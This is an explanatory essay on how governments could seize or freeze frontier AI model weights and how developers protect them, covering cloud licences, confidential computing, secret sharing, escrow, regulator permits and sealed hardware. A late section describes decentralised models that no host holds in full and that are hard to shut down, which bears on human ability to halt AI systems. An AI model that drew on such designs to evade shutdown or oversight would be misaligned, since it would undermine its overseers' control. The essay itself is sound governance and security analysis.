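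Microsoft very probably has working copies of OpenAI's released models, and may have some of the unreleased ones. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in early 2026, the two companies described their arrangement as "license and access" to IP across OpenAI's models. On Microsoft's earnings call that April, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the company had a frontier model "royalty free, with all the IP rights" and fully planned to exploit it. A right to use weights doesn't prove that Microsoft has the files, but it could hardly exploit the model for six years without a copy it could run.

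The 2025 list of rights also covers everything a recipient needs to run a seized model, and the fine-tuning code would help the recipient change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's methods for the original training fell under the more limited research rights.

OpenAI's encryption keys therefore probably wouldn't prevent a government from obtaining the company's released models. The government could order Microsoft to hand over its own copy, and OpenAI might not hear about it. The Stored Communications Act would be less likely to apply, because Microsoft has permission to use this copy in its own products and isn't just storing it for a customer. Moving all of OpenAI's training to AWS wouldn't change this, since Microsoft's licence covers the models wherever OpenAI trains them.

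If a government ordered Microsoft only to suspend OpenAI as a customer, OpenAI's rented machines would shut down, but Microsoft's licence would still let it run OpenAI's models in its own products. To take a model out of use, the order would have to name the model as well as the customer.

OpenAI's unreleased models are where it has the most to protect, and the public terms are least clear about them. Keeping the encryption key for a rented machine outside Microsoft's control could still help protect them.

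### When the developer owns the data centers

Google develops Gemini, designs the TPU chips it runs on and operates the data centers. Customer-held keys can't protect Gemini from an order to the provider, because Google would be both the customer and the provider. A court could order Google to decrypt the weights, even if a different Google department held the key.

A government can order Amazon to preserve the files of a developer that rents its storage and forbid Amazon to tell the developer, but it can't get Gemini's weights from Google's cloud division without Google's lawyers finding out. Google can therefore at least contest the order before complying. Meta has the same advantage for models on its own storage.

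Confidential computing could still limit how many Google employees can reach the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies it for the highest-risk models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Google's TPU chips reportedly didn't support confidential computing, so Google may have to add support before it can meet its own specification on those chips.

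The other situations apply when Google hosts another company's model. Google rents machines to Anthropic and resells Claude, so as a provider it could receive an order about Claude, even though it also competes with Anthropic.

### Customer keys for users of AI services

Several AI companies let business users bring their own encryption keys. These products protect the user's data from the AI company, so they are not evidence that a model's weights are under customer-held keys.

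OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management uses the same envelope encryption as cloud storage. The root key stays in the customer's own key service at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, and OpenAI has to ask that service to decrypt a data key before it can open a stored file.

When a business using ChatGPT controls its own encryption key, OpenAI is in the cloud provider's position and the business is in that of a developer storing checkpoints. If the business withdraws its key, OpenAI can no longer open the business's stored files, but the model keeps running for everyone else. OpenAI couldn't sensibly encrypt the model weights with customers' keys, because thousands of businesses use the same weights and any one of them could then shut the model down.

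Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, goes further with a service that runs in confidential mode. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how the user's program checks an attestation and then encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it. Cohere operates the machines but can't see the prompts or the answers. The document lists keys for memory, requests and sharing between machines, but none specifically for the stored weights. The protected memory should hide the weights from the host while the model runs, but Cohere trained the model and presumably has other copies.

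Bedrock users can also use their own key to encrypt a model they have fine-tuned. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that AWS manages and stores these models. The company that developed the original model doesn't control the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate aims that need separate designs. A system can protect one without the other. An announcement of "confidential AI" is therefore weak evidence that the model's weights are protected, unless the company explains who can release the key that decrypts them.

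### RAND's security levels and what developers have done since

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand, and most discussion of the subject still uses this scale. SL1 covers attacks by amateurs, SL2 those by professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 those by criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 cover attacks by states, with SL5 reserved for the top-priority operations of the most capable ones.

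Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what the top two levels ask of confidential computing. RAND strongly recommends it for the weights when it is available, with three assurances:

1. The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
2. The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
3. The developer specifies, audits and signs the code in advance, and the audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights.

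A careful developer can meet the third condition now, and can meet the second with some risk of losing the key in a power cut. The first is harder to meet because AMD and Intel don't design their server TEEs to stop physical attacks. A developer could add locked rooms and guards, but in a rented data center the provider usually supplies both.

According to SecurityWeek's 2024 summary, RAND's report suggested that some of the necessary measures could take five years, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out. Protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

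Developers have since endorsed confidential computing more clearly than they have adopted it. Gekker and colleagues list OpenAI's call to extend trusted computing to AI chips, Anthropic's design paper with Pattern Labs, and Google DeepMind's framework. They also write that safety policies require stronger security, "possibly including confidential computing", for models at or above ASL-4 (a level on Anthropic's scale of model risk). OpenAI's call is a recommendation, Anthropic's paper is a design, and the policies apply only once a model is judged dangerous enough, so none of them establishes that a developer's main service uses confidential computing today.

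Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production inference, but they call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". A developer has to manage keys for a huge number of machines, fit attestation into frequent software updates, and investigate failures without looking inside the protected area. Slower performance is also a deterrent, particularly for training. The projects Gekker and colleagues describe focus mostly on inference, so the checkpoints of a model in training are likely to be less protected than the finished model.

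More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research helped choose the priorities in that paper, and they ranked confidential computing fourth. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests they didn't think today's TEEs were enough. Gekker works for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers and benefits if they think their security needs much more work, so some caution is warranted. Two people who wrote the paper also worked on RAND's 2024 report, so these sources aren't fully independent.

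Thiergart, who works on security for AI data centers, gives a similar estimate. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but stressed that developers don't state this publicly. If the guess is right, most frontier developers were still working on defences against criminals and insiders, two levels below what RAND recommends against the most capable states.

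SL5 is still at the planning stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn RAND's description into detailed requirements, is in its first revision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

### How protection against theft limits a provider under orders

Developers mostly buy security to stop spies, criminals and dishonest employees, but an engineer copying weights under a court order would have to get past many of the same controls. If the provider's staff can't read a machine's memory, a court order doesn't enable them to read it unless the provider first changes the machine.

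As with AWS's key service, when the provider's own controls require people's approval, an order can direct all of them to give it. Controls outside the provider, such as a key service run by the developer, are much more effective against such an order.

A developer worried about government orders would therefore want much the same security that RAND recommends against states, with someone other than the cloud provider giving final approval. It would also have an easier time in court than a developer that built a system purely to defeat orders, because it could truthfully cite the threat of espionage. Governments that want developers to resist foreign spies are, to some extent, asking for systems that would also slow those governments' own orders to cloud providers.

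The strictest designs could limit the developer's own access too. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to isolate the weights from the start of training so that even its own staff can't access them directly. A stolen password, a bribed researcher or an order that relied on one cooperative employee would then not be enough to get a copy. The company could still change the system under a court order, but this would take more people and time. It would also have to avoid handing out less protected copies, because the model would be no safer than the Bedrock account or licensee's server that later ran it.

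## Ways to hold weights under an order without giving anyone a working copy

A government may want to take a model out of use without obtaining a copy. It could order the provider to freeze the developer's checkpoints, so that the files survive but nobody can run them. If only the developer has the root key, the provider can almost do this by locking the encrypted files, but the developer can still make them permanently unreadable by erasing the key. To prevent that, someone else must be able to recover the key, and anyone who can recover it can probably also use it to decrypt the weights.

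### Splitting a key

Cryptographers can divide a key among several people so that only a large enough group can recover it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the best-known method. It starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number instead.

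The simplest useful version has three shares, any two of which recover the secret. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 5. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, in this case 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The shares are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3:

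- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 14, which leaves 3

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Two people with the first and third shares can calculate it together. From x = 1 to x = 3, the line goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

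Someone with only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8, modulo 11. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 7, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the slope was random, all eleven secrets are equally likely, and the share reveals nothing about which is correct.

Splitting a real 256-bit key works the same way, with a much larger prime in place of 11. Each share is about as long as the key, so three shares come to roughly 100 bytes however large the checkpoint is. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of people needed to rebuild the key from two to three.

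A developer could also split the weights. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each party some of a model's parameters, and tested how much training it would take to replace the missing ones. The type and location of the missing parameters affected the difficulty more than their number did. Part of a model can therefore give its holder a useful head start on rebuilding the rest, whereas one share of a key doesn't help recover the key. For a frozen checkpoint, splitting the key is safer and much simpler.

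### Who should have the shares

Suppose the developer gets the first share, a court-appointed custodian the second and a regulator the third. The provider keeps the encrypted files but has no share.

If the developer refuses to cooperate or erases its share, the custodian and the regulator can still recover the key. The files survive, but those two can decrypt them with the provider's help. A single government that can give orders to both has access to a working copy.

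No choice of threshold avoids this. If the others can recover the key without the developer, they can read the model, and if they can't, the developer can destroy it. But a government can choose how many independent people would have to agree. Shamir suggested giving more important people several shares. In the last column below, any three of five shares recover the key. The developer has two, and the regulator, the custodian and a second custodian in another country have one each.

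| Event | Any two of three | All three | Weighted, three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer erases its part | The other two can open the files | Nobody can | The other three can, together |
| Regulator and court custodian collude | They can open the files | They can't | They can't |
| Developer and one other holder collude | They can open the files | They can't | They can open the files |
| One outside holder loses a share | The other two can open the files | Nobody can | The developer and either remaining holder can |

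The weighted version seems the best of these for a freeze, because it survives the loss of any one holder and no single government can easily open the files. But the developer needs only one ally to get the model back, so the provider's lock on the files has to stay in place as well.

A similar arrangement already protects the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that uses the system's top-level signing key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the system. But they meet at planned ceremonies where everyone wants the same result, while the parties to a dispute over a frozen model would want different ones.

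Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. If a model is already frozen, paralysis only keeps it frozen, which suits the government but could ruin the developer as newer models overtake its own. A model in service is more vulnerable to vetoes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that sharing control is worthwhile only if the parties don't shut the system down so often that it becomes useless.

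Someone also has to split the key. If the developer does it, the developer has had the whole key and may have kept a copy. It could also give the custodian a meaningless number instead of a real share. Verifiable secret sharing, a technique from 1985, lets the holders check that their shares are consistent with each other, but it can't show that no copy of the key exists.

The holders can avoid this by generating the key and decrypting with it jointly, so that it never exists in one place. They could then decrypt one checkpoint's data keys without exposing a root key that protects other models. In January, NIST (2026) called for public submissions of methods including joint key generation and decryption. According to NIST, the process was still in preview talks in the autumn, so a developer that wanted this today would have to rely on methods NIST hasn't finished reviewing.

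A training run can't wait for several officials every time it saves a checkpoint. Public-key encryption avoids the delay because anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holders of the private key can decrypt. The developer could encrypt one checkpoint a day with a public key and split the matching private key among several holders. It would keep its ordinary checkpoints for restarting the run, and the provider would lock those in an emergency. The developer would have to set this up beforehand, and the arrangement wouldn't affect copies stored elsewhere.

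### Four other arrangements

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can train or run only if several parties agree. Most such arrangements need preparation, and all of them miss some copies:

| Arrangement | What must exist before the emergency | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow: an outsider has a copy of the key | A tested deposit of every new key, and rules for its release | Unencrypted copies and copies under undeclared keys |
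| Regulator's consent to key release | A key service that can't work without the regulator | Models already running, unless their permits expire, and copies under other keys |
| Secure weight module: sealed hardware stores and runs the model | The hardware, which nobody makes yet | Training checkpoints and the copy used to load the module |
| Proof of a sealed file's contents | Protected hardware that records what the developer saves, or a developer willing to help later | Every file except the one it describes |

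### Key escrow

Escrow is the simplest way to stop a developer from destroying a preserved model, but a government can get a working copy with one order to the custodian and another to the provider.

The best-known attempt at escrow was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypted phones. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, but both answered to the president, so the split offered little protection against the government itself. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the escrow and still use the chip's encryption. The government eventually dropped the plan.

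A developer could cheat more simply by depositing the key to a decoy. The custodian would have to test each deposit against the real files, preferably inside a TEE so that the test didn't expose the weights. A developer that frequently trains new models creates many keys, so one missed deposit could leave the newest model outside the scheme.

Depositing the weights themselves would be worse, because they could then be stolen from the custodian too. Encrypting the deposit would help, but someone would have to protect that key.

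### A regulator's consent to key release

A regulator can have a veto over a model without having its key. The developer's key service could check a machine's attestation and also require a permit signed by the regulator before releasing the key. If the regulator stops signing permits, no new machine can load the weights, and the regulator still can't read them.

The developer could change its own key service to ignore the permits, so the service needs protection from the developer too. One option is to split the key between the developer and the regulator and combine the halves only inside a TEE running software both have approved. If either half were lost, nobody could open the files, so both halves would need backups. The arrangement would also be vulnerable to physical attacks on the TEE by the provider.

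The permits should expire, because otherwise a machine that has already loaded the weights keeps running after the regulator withdraws consent. The approved software would have to check the date and stop itself when the permit expires. Expiring permits also reduce paperwork. The 54-day Llama 3 run had about 460 failures, so approving each restart separately would be impractical, but daily permits would require only 54 approvals. However, an outage at the regulator could stop the run just as an order would.

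Some developers might accept such a scheme voluntarily. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that a firm could share control of a model with an outsider to prove that the firm follows a rule, since the outsider would know when and how the firm used it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model can't run outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants the decryption key. Several parties might have to approve the key's release jointly. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the technology is one to five years away.

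Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking doesn't stop the original developer from misusing the model internally, which makes it a poor fit for an order against the developer. Model locking also gives the oversight body a key that, together with the encrypted file and an authorised chip, would be enough to run the model, so a permit that contains no key is safer.

Another proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then needs a new licence. This does not change the weight files, but it could stop a copy that nobody knew about if the copy was running on chips that require these licences. A firmware version might be ready within a year, though well-resourced attackers might tamper with it or forge licences.

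### Sealed hardware for weights

The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would go further than a TEE by storing the weights and doing all the computation inside one tamper-resistant device. The device would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions. Its weight memory could be written only once, and fixed pathways would keep the weights from reaching the area that handles inputs and outputs. Outside users could send prompts and receive answers, but couldn't request the weights.

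A government that seized such a module would have custody of a model it couldn't copy. It might still be able to run the model, because the module would answer prompts. To prevent this, the module would need to require a permit or a split key at start-up. Gekker and colleagues leave open who should generate and hold the module's keys, and say the choice has significant policy implications.

The module is also designed to erase its secrets if someone tampers with it, so a careless seizure could destroy the model the government meant to preserve. A freeze would therefore need a sealed backup elsewhere.

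Because the module only runs finished models, it couldn't protect the checkpoints of a training run, which change constantly. It also wouldn't stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The complete module doesn't exist yet and is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimated that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years.

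RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole building. It describes facilities designed to protect trained models against the most capable states, partly with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Such a facility might be easier to build than a module, but it needs an operator, and if the provider fills that role, the government can send the order to the provider.

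### Proving what a sealed file contains

Before freezing a file for six months, a court would want to know it is the right one. The developer could help by giving the court a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the unencrypted checkpoint combined with a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights. If someone later decrypts the file, the developer can disclose the random number and the court can check whether the contents match the commitment.

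This proves only that the developer has kept its account consistent. A developer could seal a decoy and commit to it, so the court needs evidence that connects the file to a model people have used.

Attestation could provide evidence of what was done with a model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an operation, such as fine-tuning or answering prompts, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and signs hashes of its inputs and outputs. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the model. On a prototype with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, common operations took less than 11% longer than under ordinary confidential computing.

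A developer could apply the same method to a freeze in three steps:

1. When it saves a checkpoint, a program in a TEE hashes the weights, encrypts them and signs a receipt containing the hash of the weights and the hash of the encrypted file.
2. When the model goes into service, the machines that run it sign a statement containing the hash of the weights they loaded.
3. The court compares the two hashes of the weights, then checks that the provider's encrypted file matches the receipt.

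If everything matches, the frozen file contains the model that was in service. If the developer changed the weights' number format before deployment, the hashes won't match, and the developer would need another attestation for the conversion.

The system can only record operations that ran in protected hardware, and frontier training mostly doesn't. A developer that kept no receipts could still release the key to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running an inspection program, which would load the frozen file and compare that model's answers with the public model's. But the developer would have to help during the emergency, when it may be unwilling to.

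These proofs also depend on the chips being secure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest similar checks for countries that want to evaluate each other's models, but warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by states. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the developer had another copy.

### Models that no host has in full

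The arrangements described so far start with a complete model and restrict who can open it. Some developers of decentralised AI want to avoid having a complete copy anywhere. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's layers into stages and gives each participant one. The participants pass intermediate results along the chain, so they can train and run the model together without any of them having all the weights.

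An attacker might collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 4, the model multiplies by 24. The participants might double the first number and halve the second, giving 12 and 2, and later triple the first and divide the second by three, giving 36 and 2/3. The product stays 24, but someone who copied the 12 and later the 2/3 would have a model that multiplies by 8. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers.

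Long and colleagues tested this on models of up to about one billion parameters. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3%. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch. They simulated the network only on single machines and assumed that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of it.

That assumption fails if one provider hosts every participant, because the provider could copy all the stages at once. A government could do the same by sending orders to enough hosts at the same time, because stages copied in the same interval between changes fit together. The design therefore protects the weights only if the hosts are spread across many companies and countries, which also makes the model hard to stop.

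*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls the difficulty of shutting a model down the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. A model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online, and participants who earn money from it have a reason to stay. Outsiders might ruin a training run by joining it and submitting bad updates, but good checks on participants' work would block that. Physically cutting communications might then be the only way to stop the model.

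Long still thinks decentralisation reduces the overall danger, because the training methods are public and no company or country controls the model alone. The later paper acknowledges more openly that the design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help those who want to host harmful AI "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". It suggests that varied participants monitor the model and enforce rules together, which would work only if enough of them wanted to.

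This is close to the worst case for a government that wants a freeze, because there is no complete file to preserve and no single host whose refusal would stop the model.

### The dispute over mandated access

Governments could require developers to adopt one of these arrangements. Supporters of a state power to halt AI want control that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Barnett and colleagues argue that the infrastructure must exist before anyone needs it, because without it, governments would struggle to halt AI even if they wanted to.

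Security researchers have objected to mandatory government access since the Clipper chip, because anyone who steals the government's credentials or bribes its staff can use the same access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone Greece's network listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, through wiretapping functions built for the police. In 2024, US officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone networks and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. An escrow service holding the keys to several frontier models would attract the same kind of attacker.

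Supporters rightly answer that a halt doesn't require reading the weights. A permit system adds a barrier but no new way to decrypt them. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key would still need the developer's key to get the weights. An attacker could misuse the regulator's veto to shut down a service that hospitals or businesses rely on. That would be serious, but the service could be restored, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights.

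The researchers can reply that an emergency system has to work quickly, often at night and under pressure, which makes a forged request more likely to succeed. Splitting the authority reduces this risk, but each extra approval slows the response. This is a strong argument against escrow but a weaker one against a veto, because the damage from a false veto can usually be reversed.

Civil-liberties critics worry more about the government than about thieves. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. A government with a working copy of a model could ignore such limits, and Gekker and colleagues note that relatively little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, and acknowledge that their own measures would significantly expand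 governments' authority.

They reply that if governments wait until dangerous models have spread, controlling them would take much more invasive measures, and even those might fail. Limited oversight of a few large developers now could spare everyone else those measures later.

That is persuasive about monitoring data centers, but it doesn't justify giving the state a key. The critics can also point out that a government could cripple a company it disliked by freezing its best model for six months, without reading a single weight. Court approval and an expiry date would limit this, though an order that lapses automatically could release a dangerous model.

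The two sides disagree most about whether anyone but the developer should be able to open a preserved file. This hardly matters if the order is only meant to halt the model, because erasing the key to the only copy also achieves that. Preservation matters when the file is evidence, or when the developer may deserve its model back. In the second case, the developer has strong reason to keep the key safe unless it expects the government to read the weights. If it believes the government can't open the frozen file, it may therefore have less reason to destroy the key than it would under escrow.
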